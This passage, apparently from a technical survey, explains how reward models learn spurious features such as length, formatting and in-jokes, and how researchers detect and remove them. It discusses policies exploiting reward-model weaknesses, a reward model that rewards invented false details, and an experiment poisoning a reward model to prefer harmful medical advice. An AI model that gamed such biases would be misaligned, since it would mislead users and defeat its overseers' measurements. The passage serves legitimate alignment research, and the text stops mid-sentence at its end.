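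Both lines subtract the score of a rewrite without the feature from the score of a rewrite with it. The average of δ over all responses estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change on average if a response gained the feature and nothing else changed. For the two reviews, δ is 0 and −0.1, so the estimate is −0.05. With only one rewrite each, the estimate would be −1.0. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

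A developer can also average δ separately for responses that originally had the feature and those that didn't. The two averages may differ, because adding a list to plain prose may not have the same effect as removing one. If the developer worries that a policy will add lists everywhere, the average for responses that originally had no lists is more relevant.

### When the rewriting errors don't cancel

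RATE's estimate is unbiased if the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score does not depend on whether the feature is present.

One example in *RATE* appears to break the first condition. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to be negative in tone and then positive again. The answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and the negative version changed this to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and then rose to 0.109. RATE would count the full 0.070 rise as an effect of tone, although the rewrite had also reversed a factual claim. A second rewrite can't cancel an error that occurs in only one direction. Some texts also have no tone to reverse. For instance, a neutral question about folding clothes contained the phrase "frustratingly square" after two rewrites.

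The second condition matters especially for forum text. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five forum, which GPT-4o rewrote to be longer or shorter and then rewrote again to reverse the change. One is an untidy comment about early shooting games, written without capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, the longer rewrite 0.155 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives an estimated length effect of 0.038, while RATE's estimate is 0.007. Averaged over all eight answers, the two estimates are 0.019 and 0.002. Eight answers are too few to measure a length preference, but they show how easily the effect of tidier writing can be mistaken for an effect of length. RATE removes the effect of tidying by comparing texts that GPT-4o has already tidied, so its estimate applies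 to untidy forum replies only if length has the same effect on them.

On the full datasets, RATE also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a comparison of average scores did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may be true of some reports, but an average effect near zero can also hide gains for some answers and losses for others. GPT-4o may also lengthen answers differently from the way a policy would learn to pad them.

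A developer can check whether the errors cancel by repeating the test on datasets that differ in how often the suspected feature occurs with other features. If RATE's estimate changes, the errors don't cancel. The method is cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about 60 dollars.

### Correct and incorrect answers in several styles

Counterfactual pairs measure the size of an effect in points, but they don't show whether it is large enough to make the reward model choose a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, coding and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and GPT-4o wrote both in every category except safety. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors into correct answers, which people then checked. For mathematics and coding, the researchers sampled several answers and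 used automatic checks to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

Each response appears in three styles: detailed with Markdown, detailed in plain text, and concise. GPT-4o made the plain version by removing the Markdown and the concise one by summarising the plain version.

In one example, a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.48 points to the correct explanation, 4.47 to a version that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

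Three styles of each response give nine comparisons per prompt. In the grid below, the numbers in brackets are invented reward model scores, and each cell shows whether the model ranks the correct response higher.

| | Incorrect, concise (1.5) | Incorrect, plain (2.3) | Incorrect, Markdown (2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (2.0) | yes | no | no |
| Correct, plain (2.6) | yes | yes | no |
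| Correct, Markdown (3.1) | yes | yes | yes |

Normal accuracy comes from the diagonal, where the styles match, and is 3 out of 3. Easy accuracy comes from the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and is also 3 out of 3. Hard accuracy comes from the three cells above the diagonal, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, and is 0 out of 3. This reward model scores the correct response higher whenever the styles match, but it gives more points for a more elaborate style than for correctness.

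A model with a hard accuracy of 50 per cent is therefore not necessarily guessing. A model that guesses scores about 50 per cent on all three measures. One that judges only by style scores 100 per cent on easy, about 50 on normal and 0 on hard, and one that ignores style should score about the same on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better sign of reliance on style than hard accuracy alone. Of the 20 leading models in the original comparison, SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy, at 69.4 per cent, but its easy accuracy was only 57.5 per cent, so it apparently prefers the simpler style.

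The table compares original results with those that Shinoda and colleagues published in 2026.

| Reward model | Year of result | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron 340B | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| FsfairX | 2024 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| FsfairX | 2026 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| GRM 2B | 2026 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
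| INF-ORM 70B | 2026 | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024, yet its hard accuracy was below chance, and lower still in mathematics and coding, at 28.4 and 30.7 per cent. INF-ORM's 52.4 per cent is not clear evidence of improvement, because FsfairX, which appears in both comparisons, also gained 6.5 points without changing. Much of that gain may come from a difference in averaging. Liu and colleagues give each of the four subjects equal weight. Weighting every prompt equally instead would raise FsfairX's overall average from 67.0 to about 70.0, close to the 71.3 that Shinoda and colleagues report. The 2026 comparison also leaves out many newer reward models, such as Skywork's second generation, so it doesn't show how well the best current models resist style bias.

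The grid doesn't isolate style perfectly either. Incorrect chat answers in detailed plain text average 406 tokens and correct ones 351, so even normal accuracy partly depends on length. A summary may also leave out the error that made an answer incorrect. The grid covers only length and Markdown, so a developer who suspects another feature has to build a new grid.

### Leaving out whole groups

Developers often test a reward model on pairs chosen at random from the same dataset as its training pairs, so any artefact it learns from the dataset also helps it on the test. If they instead leave a whole community, generator or group of raters out of training and test on that group, artefacts learned from the other groups help only where the held-out group shares them.

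Low accuracy on the missing group is not enough to confirm a suspected feature, because that group's choices may be harder for any model to predict. A fairer comparison uses a second reward model trained on the same number of pairs, including some from that group. Suppose a model trained without the baking subreddit ranks 66 per cent of new baking pairs correctly, and one trained with it ranks 72 per cent correctly. The subreddit's votes added 6 points. That gain includes both knowledge about bread and a preference for Kevin, and the test can't separate the two. The test also can't reveal a preference that every community shares, such as one for long replies.

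Developers can also hold out prompts. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unpublished questions from real users, and its developers checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. This drop is weak evidence of how much they depend on familiar prompts, because the format changed too. A model now has to rank one correct response above three incorrect ones. A model that wins each comparison with probability 0.9 would beat all three only 73 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. In practice they aren't, so the new format probably lowers such a model's score by somewhat less than 17 points.

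One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Scoring "red" far above "green" therefore counts against it.

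*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tested whether a reward model's preference for harmful advice in one field spreads to others. Puri and Prakash took a second-generation Skywork reward model built on Llama and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical advice written by the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the harmful response marked as preferred. They then tested it on 799 pairs covering medicine and seven other fields, written by Claude Opus 4.8, a language model left out of the further training. The share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful advice higher rose from 0 to 87.6 per cent. Because the test pairs came from a different language model, a quirk found only in DeepSeek's writing can't explain the rise.

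A quirk of the instructions still could, because the researchers used the same procedure to create both sets of prompts. Their harmful answers also tend to be the more reassuring ones. In one, a parent whose two-year-old has just had a first seizure reads that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. A reward model might learn to favour reassurance instead of harm, and changing the generator wouldn't expose this. When the researchers switched to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the share fell to 16.9 per cent, even though Claude had written these pairs too. Changing the generator lowered the share by at most 12 points, so changing the kind of question mattered far more. The harm in the answers also changed with the questions, which may explain part of the drop.

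A control experiment by Puri and Prakash shows how a style feature can still affect a reward model's choices when the responses come from a different generator. They trained another copy of the reward model on medical advice in which both responses were sound and the politer one counted as preferred. It then scored the harmful response higher in 9.5 per cent of the Claude pairs. A style-only baseline would have revealed this risk. In 41 per cent of the training pairs, only the preferred response contained an exclamation mark, so a rule that picked that response in those pairs and guessed in the rest would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. The preferred responses also contained 37 per cent more hedging words. After training, the correlation between hedging and the reward model's choices on the Claude pairs rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Claude's harmful responses happened to hedge more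 than its sound ones, which Puri and Prakash suggest may explain some of the 9.5 per cent.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

Suppose the developers of the baking reward model suspect that it gives extra points for mentioning Kevin. Higher average scores for replies that mention him wouldn't confirm this, because the regulars who mention him may also give better advice. A style-only classifier would show whether his name predicts the votes, and so whether training could have led the model to reward it, but not whether it did.

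Deleting the Kevin joke by hand and scoring the reply again would show directly how much the joke affected that reply's score. Adding the joke to replies without it would show how much a policy could raise its score by using it. The developers could test whether the bonus can outweigh good advice by scoring a small set of sound and unsound replies, each with and without the joke. Even if the unsound replies never outscored the sound ones, a policy could still learn to mention Kevin in every answer.

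Repeating the deletion test on a reward model trained without the baking subreddit could show where the bonus came from. If the bonus disappears, the original model probably learned it from that subreddit's votes. None of these tests can show whether the bonus is a fault, because that depends on whether the readers know who Kevin is.

The tests also do not reliably predict how a trained policy will behave. The reward model that came to prefer harmful advice in 87.6 per cent of pairs lost only 5.3 points on RewardBench 2 and still scored higher than an unmodified Skywork model built on Qwen. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies, but it is based on only four reward models and is not statistically significant.

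Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train versions of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompt predicted these votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak. Nine models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the explanation gives developers a reason to check the worst cell of a grid as well as the average.

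The best reward model also depends on the policy. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, policies could turn out significantly worse when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not always the best to train with.

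## Finding features that nobody suspected

The tests in the previous section require somebody to think of a feature, such as length or Kevin, before checking whether a reward model rewards it. To find features that nobody has thought of, researchers need a source of candidates and a way to discard the wrong ones. They can search the comparison pairs for features that a reward model could have learned, or search the model's scores for features that it does reward.

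### Learning features from the pairs

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searches seven preference datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input using a few active features. The search has three steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train the autoencoder to rebuild the difference from a stock of 32 features, with about four active in each pair. A feature is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does.
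2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that agrees best with the feature's values. If even that agreement isn't statistically significant, they drop the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to the labels:

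P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how the feature relates to preference among pairs with the same difference in word count.

The labels are used only in the third step. The first two steps describe what raters could express a preference about. If both responses in every pair are equally cheerful, no number of labels can show whether raters like cheerfulness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their users the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's features mostly concern whether a response engages with a contentious topic, and in what tone, whereas Community Alignment's concern content, such as whether a response discusses the environment. This is probably because PRISM's responses came from many language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers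 with diverse values.

The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The embeddings also cover the responses but not the prompt, so the method will struggle to find a feature such as sycophancy, which depends on what the user believes.

How much the features explain varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On Chatbot Arena, the features reached 0.700, compared with 0.716 for a reward model trained on the same data. On Reddit, the features reached 0.717 and the reward model 0.833. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features do not account for about 70 per cent of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

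The features resemble the reasons people give. Annotators explained some of their choices in Community Alignment, and 60.4 per cent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

### Where communities and raters prefer opposite things

The table gives some results for the five datasets the researchers studied most closely. The last column shows how many percentage points a feature added to a response's predicted chance of winning, with length held constant. The Reddit pairs come from a later version of SHP.

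| Dataset | Feature | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refusing the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Complying with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
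| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so these features can't be compared directly across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore picked 12 features general enough to occur in several datasets, and had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed more of each in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Direct answers and structured formatting tended to be preferred in every dataset. On other features, preferences in Reddit and Arena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A flippant joke in place of advice made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the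 largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of that tone. Reddit voters favoured a critical stance that stresses harms, which Community Alignment's annotators disliked.

These opposite signs don't prove that the groups would disagree about the same two replies. Forum members wrote the Reddit jokes, while a language model wrote the HH-RLHF jokes, which may have been worse or come at a worse moment. Either way, if a developer mixes the datasets, the reward model is trained to score jokes higher in one and lower in the other, and it can fit both patterns only by distinguishing which dataset a pair resembles.

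Annotators within one dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, annotators chose answers in lists much more often than answers in paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learns a single score from all the labels will favour lists for everyone.

The preference against refusals on Arena is the least expected result. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A small reward model trained on Arena votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9 per cent of RewardBench 2's safety questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model, the figure rose to 46.2 per cent. This is good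 evidence that the reward model had learned from the pattern the autoencoder found.

### Rules that a program can run

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts with a description of each feature, whereas an autoencoder feature starts as a column of numbers and is named afterwards. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains more than five list items". For each pattern, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs any faults. A program then merges near-duplicates and runs every remaining rule on the whole dataset.

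UNMASK then uses the odds ratio to measure how well each rule predicts the labels. Suppose 60 of 80 responses with headings are preferred (odds of 3 to 1), and 40 of 120 without headings are preferred (odds of 1 to 2). The odds ratio is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6. UNMASK keeps a rule if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, and if both conditions also hold on a held-out 30 per cent of the examples.

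Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on the six subsets of RewardBench 2. On the safety questions, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161 and always marked the correct response. The strongest clue was Markdown headings on factual questions and a teacher-like opening on mathematics. In the subset of questions with several equally good answers, length still predicted the label, with an odds ratio of 2. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest rules concerned something other than particular words, mostly length and formatting.

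None of the 95 candidates survived on Precise IF, the subset about following exact instructions. Correct and incorrect responses may look alike on the surface, or the difference may depend on the instruction, in which case a fixed rule about the response can't capture it. Ravuru and Srivastava say their search can't separate these two explanations. A third possibility is lack of data, because the benchmark is small and a weak pattern has to reach significance twice.

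They describe the results as recovering known biases of reward models, but ran no reward model on these pairs. *RewardBench 2* is also a test set rather than a training set, so the rules show how a reward model could score well on it for the wrong reason, for example by favouring any response that apologises and refuses.

### Why a model may not use what its data contain

Ravuru and Srivastava did test whether ordinary text classifiers use each feature. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten features that predicted the labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o edit sentences to remove a feature without changing the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six.

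One rule matches sentence pairs with a common word such as "is" or "there" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. These pairs had more than five times the odds of being contradictions. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by about 7 percentage points and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Both models had the same training data, so the correlation in the data doesn't show whether a model relies on it.

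The evidence is weaker for the example the paper emphasises, a rule about "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other. This rule had the highest odds ratio, 10, but neither model passed the test for using it. However, the test had only 27 edited pairs, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two features that BERT did pass the test for using.

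In film reviews, the search found words such as "superb" and "terrible", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Removing them changed the predictions by less than one point, because a review that calls a film terrible usually gives other signs of dislike. Erasing everything the classifier represented about these words, however, reduced its accuracy from 92 to 72 per cent. A small effect from removing one feature may mean that the model can use several others in its place.

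A reward model's preferences can differ from the patterns in its training data. As the two-feature example showed, a model that measures quality fully can ignore length even if length predicts the label. A model may also have a preference, inherited from its base model, that does not appear in the comparison pairs, so searching them would not reveal it.

### Searching the reward model

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches the scores instead, and needs no access to the training data or to the model's internal states. It defines a bias with two numbers, both measured on counterfactual pairs that differ mainly in an attribute A:

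R(A) = average score with A − average score without A

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

The judge is the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attribute is a bias if the reward model favours it (R(A) > 0) but the judge does not (J(A) < 0.5).

The search covers 20 topics that the researchers wrote by hand. For each topic, language models write user prompts, several open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads the answers to a prompt alongside their scores and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention that the purpose is to find biases, because mentioning it might lead the model to repeat the well-known ones.

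After merging similar proposals, the researchers measure R and J for every candidate, keep those that best combine a high R with a low J, and ask a language model for variations on them. They then repeat these three steps. The final candidates have to pass a test on new prompts, with language models from three companies doing the rewriting. A manual check then removes duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't object to.

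Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Seventeen candidates from seven of the topics passed. Ten of these were significant for both the reward model and the judge on a further set of unseen prompts.

One line of candidates began when one of the sampled answers about the assistant's opinion on politics happened to contain a typo. The table traces the attribute through the loop.

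| Round | Attribute | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of each single one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model disliked the first two attributes, which presumably survived because the judge disliked them even more consistently. The attribute derived from them revealed a bias that nobody would have thought to test for. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.91 means that the model predicts a 71 per cent chance that people will prefer the text with extra gaps. The preference appeared in most topics where the answer was conversational prose. Wang and colleagues didn't examine the training data, so the origin of the preference is unknown.

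The other main finding came from questions about plausible events that never happened. The loop proposed that the reward model favours a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they wrote and tested their own attribute, the presence of specific false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93 per cent, but the judge chose the response with the invented details in only 15.6 per cent of pairs.

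Rewarding invented details is probably a more serious problem than rewarding triple spaces. A policy rarely writes triple spaces, so it may never be rewarded for them during training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of some of the biases they found. Language models already invent facts, and a policy trained on these scores would receive a higher reward for doing so.

To see what the search might miss, the researchers added an artificial preference to a reward model, such as one for answers that start with "Sure". The first step often proposed the right attribute, even when random noise was much larger than the added preference. It did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the attribute. Each setting had only ten trials, but the limitation makes sense because a language model can't notice a pattern in answers that don't contain it. The loop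 may help here, as it did with spacing. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds found more and stronger biases than one large round, though the researchers ran each version only once.

### Scoring every one-word answer

If responses are short enough, researchers can score every possible one, so nobody has to propose candidates. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) took ten reward models, scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, and sorted the tokens by score. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Christian and colleagues later used the same technique in their work on inherited preferences.

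A small reward model built on Gemma 2 gave some of its highest scores to the tokens "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and some of its lowest to "murderers" and "Hitler", but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalue references to some groups of people, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that training against harmful text may have caused this. The models also gave higher scores to more common words, and models with similar training ranked the tokens quite differently.

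The advantage of scoring everything is that it can turn up words few people would have thought to test, such as "pathologist". But a one-word answer has no structure, no argument and almost no length, so the method can't detect a preference for padding or lists. A low score also doesn't show that the word would lower the score of a full answer. "Pathologist" is an odd reply to the question, and a reward model can reasonably rank it last without penalising medical advice that mentions a pathologist. A developer would have to add the word to ordinary answers and compare the scores to find out whether it lowers them.

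The rankings also depend on the prompt. When the researchers gave the models a negative version of it, the models distinguished more finely between negative words than between positive ones, the reverse of the original pattern. The Llama 3 vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, which is too many to test exhaustively, so the researchers used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring longer answers.

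### Data, model or both

*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with 50 preference pairs and generates possible reasons for the reward model's choice in each. It counts a reason as a potential bias only if the reward model disagreed with the human label on that pair, and if adding and removing the feature described in the reason each move the score in the expected direction. If a reward model agrees with people on 75 per cent of pairs, only 12 or 13 of the 50 can reveal a potential bias.

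| Method | What it examines | Where candidates come from | How it checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Data | Differences between embeddings | Regression on the labels |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, on RewardBench 2 | Data | Rules proposed by a language model | Association with the labels, repeated on held-out examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model | A language model reading scored answers | Rewriting, and a judge's disagreement |
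| Christian and colleagues | Reward model | Every token in the vocabulary | Comparison with people's rankings of concepts |
| *RewardExplainer* | Both | Explanations of single choices | Conflict with the human label, and rewriting |

Suppose nobody had noticed the joke about Kevin in the baking subreddit. The autoencoder would probably miss it, or might at best find a feature for in-jokes, because its 32 features have to cover every difference between replies. UNMASK could propose the rule "mentions Kevin" if several replies in one batch did so. Wang and colleagues' loop would be unlikely to find it, since no chatbot's answer mentions him. Scoring every token as a one-word answer to a baking question might put "Kevin" surprisingly high, and somebody would only then know to look for him in full replies.

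Researchers can also put an autoencoder inside the reward model, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). The features then describe the model's internal states, and GPT-4o names them from the texts that activate them. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. The paper sorts features into good and bad by whether they rise and fall with human preferences, but this doesn't identify the ones that wrongly raise a score. Wang and colleagues looked for such features in early experiments, but had less success than with their loop.

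### False discoveries and misleading names

A search that tests many candidates will find some associations by chance. On MNLI, UNMASK tested 172 rules against three labels, or 516 combinations. Even if no rule were related to the labels, up to about 26 combinations would reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore tighten the threshold so that, on average, at most 5 per cent of the associations they accept are false. Movva et al. and Wang et al. use the stricter Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

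Choosing the best candidates also favours those that did well by chance, so the final check needs new data. All 17 of Wang and colleagues' candidates had already passed one test, but seven failed on unseen prompts. The last test was also stricter, so some of those seven may be real features.

Statistical corrections don't help when a real effect has the wrong name. In Movva and colleagues' method, the description of a feature has to correlate with the feature's values across 300 pairs. With 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description can pass while accounting for only 3 per cent of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33 across all features, including those they dropped. The effects in the first table are therefore those of the autoencoder's features, and the names are approximate. In the comparison across datasets, GPT-5 mini applied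 the descriptions themselves, so those effects are for the features as described.

An accurate feature name can still mislead readers about why annotators reject a response. In Community Alignment, emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's chances of being chosen by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The instruction to write answers with diverse values had probably introduced it. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75 per cent of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators were right to reject the irrelevant answers, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

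### Who decides that a feature is spurious

None of these methods detects spuriousness itself. UNMASK leaves the first decision about what is spurious to GPT-4o, which has to propose patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. Apologetic refusals passed as one such pattern, although refusing is often the correct response to a safety question. The apology may be spurious, but the rule combines it with the refusal.

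Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and then rely on their own judgement. Some of their 17 candidates are plainly bad, such as telling a user which oversights lead to the discovery of unethical behaviour. Others are debatable, such as suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which one reader may find patronising and another considerate. If Claude had the same bias as the reward model, the search would discard that bias as a shared preference.

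*RewardExplainer* uses human labels as its standard and has the same weakness when the raters share the model's bias. If the subreddit's voters upvote the Kevin joke and the reward model also scores it highly, the two agree, and the joke never becomes a candidate feature.

Movva and colleagues called Arena voters' preference for compliance over refusal misaligned and reversed those labels, although the labels accurately recorded what voters preferred. Many developers would do the same, but the decision rests on a view of what a chatbot should do, which can't be derived from the votes. Reversing 1,000 labels also moved the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

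## Removing a spurious feature, and what takes its place

Movva and colleagues changed what a reward model learned about refusals by reversing 1,000 labels. Reversing labels is suitable when they are wrong for the model's purpose. With length or formatting, most labels are right and the feature merely accompanies the better answer, so developers usually keep the labels and try to stop the score from depending on the feature. They can do this by changing the training data or the trained model.

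### Adding pairs that separate quality from style

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a method that adds synthetic pairs to a preference dataset. For some pairs, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. If the model rewrote the winning reply about dense bread to get the finger test wrong, both versions would still have about 180 words and mention Kevin, so only the advice would predict the label.

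The other added pairs are ties. The researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither reply about bread helps someone who asks how to file a tax return, so if the reward model scores one above the other, it must be using something besides usefulness. The loss for a tie is

−½ (log P(A preferred to B) + log P(B preferred to A))

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. The researchers kept only the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about.

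The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on UltraFeedback. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Crome's new answers. RRM, an earlier method, adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Category | Ordinary training (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
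| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Crome's lead over RRM depends on the safety questions, and RRM does better on both kinds of chat. Some of the improvement may also come from Gemini's knowledge of good answers. In a version of the reward model that reads both responses together, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points when Gemini wrote the new answers and by 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them.

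reWordBench is a better test of shortcuts. It changes responses in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other two methods on 21 of the benchmark's 23 transformations. But Crome's accuracy was 19.8 per cent lower than on the original pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

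Crome works without anyone identifying the spurious features, because its ties include whatever differences the original answers had. But a neural network could fit these ties by giving all off-topic answers the same low score, and still keep its bonus for Kevin on questions about baking. The reWordBench results suggest that some of what the network learns carries over to on-topic answers, but they don't cover community-specific features.

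### Ties that differ only in style

Tie training, as Moya and colleagues describe it, uses more tightly controlled ties. Both responses have the same content but differ in a chosen style feature, and a coin toss decides which one is labelled as preferred. Within these pairs, style predicts neither the label nor the content, so any weight on style raises the loss.

The earlier two-feature model shows how many ties this takes. Suppose that the style differences in the ties have mean zero and variance 1, and that there are k ties for every ordinary pair. If score differences are small, the style weight divided by the content weight falls from 0.5 to

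0.5 / (1 + k)

With one tie per ordinary pair, the ratio is 0.25. Accuracy falls slightly on text like the training text, from 71.2 to 70.7 per cent, and rises from 58.8 to 64.2 per cent on the text where better answers are shorter. A model that uses content alone gets 69.1 per cent on both. With four ties per pair, the ratio is still 0.1, so removing most of the reliance can require a much larger dataset.

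*Selective Tie Learning* tries to get the same benefit from fewer ties. If m is the difference between the scores of a tie's two responses, training on the tie changes the style weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), so a tie with equal scores has no effect. Moya and colleagues train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score all the candidate ties, and keep those with the largest differences. A rule that needs more computation also estimates how each tie would affect the rest of training, but it did no better in their language-model experiments.

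The researchers tested this on policies trained with DPO from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In a version of the hotel task, seven irrelevant facts were positively correlated with a hotel's value in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1 per cent when they chose the ties by score difference and 74.6 per cent when they chose them at random. Accuracy was higher with 300 selected ties than with 750 random ones. In another task, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test, and the researchers made ties by deleting the emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with selection and 59.3 per cent without it.

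In both tasks, the researchers knew exactly what they could change without affecting quality. With ordinary text, a rewrite meant to shorten an answer may also remove a useful detail. A good reward model would then score the two versions very differently, so selecting ties by score difference would pick this faulty one before the sound ones. Training on it would teach the model to ignore the detail. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties from natural preference data.

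### Giving some pairs more weight

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, add no pairs and instead change how much each existing pair counts. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork data, then sampled many versions of it with slightly different parameters. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons of RM-Bench. If the loss on a training pair tends to be low in the same versions as the loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. Their measure of this is the susceptibility

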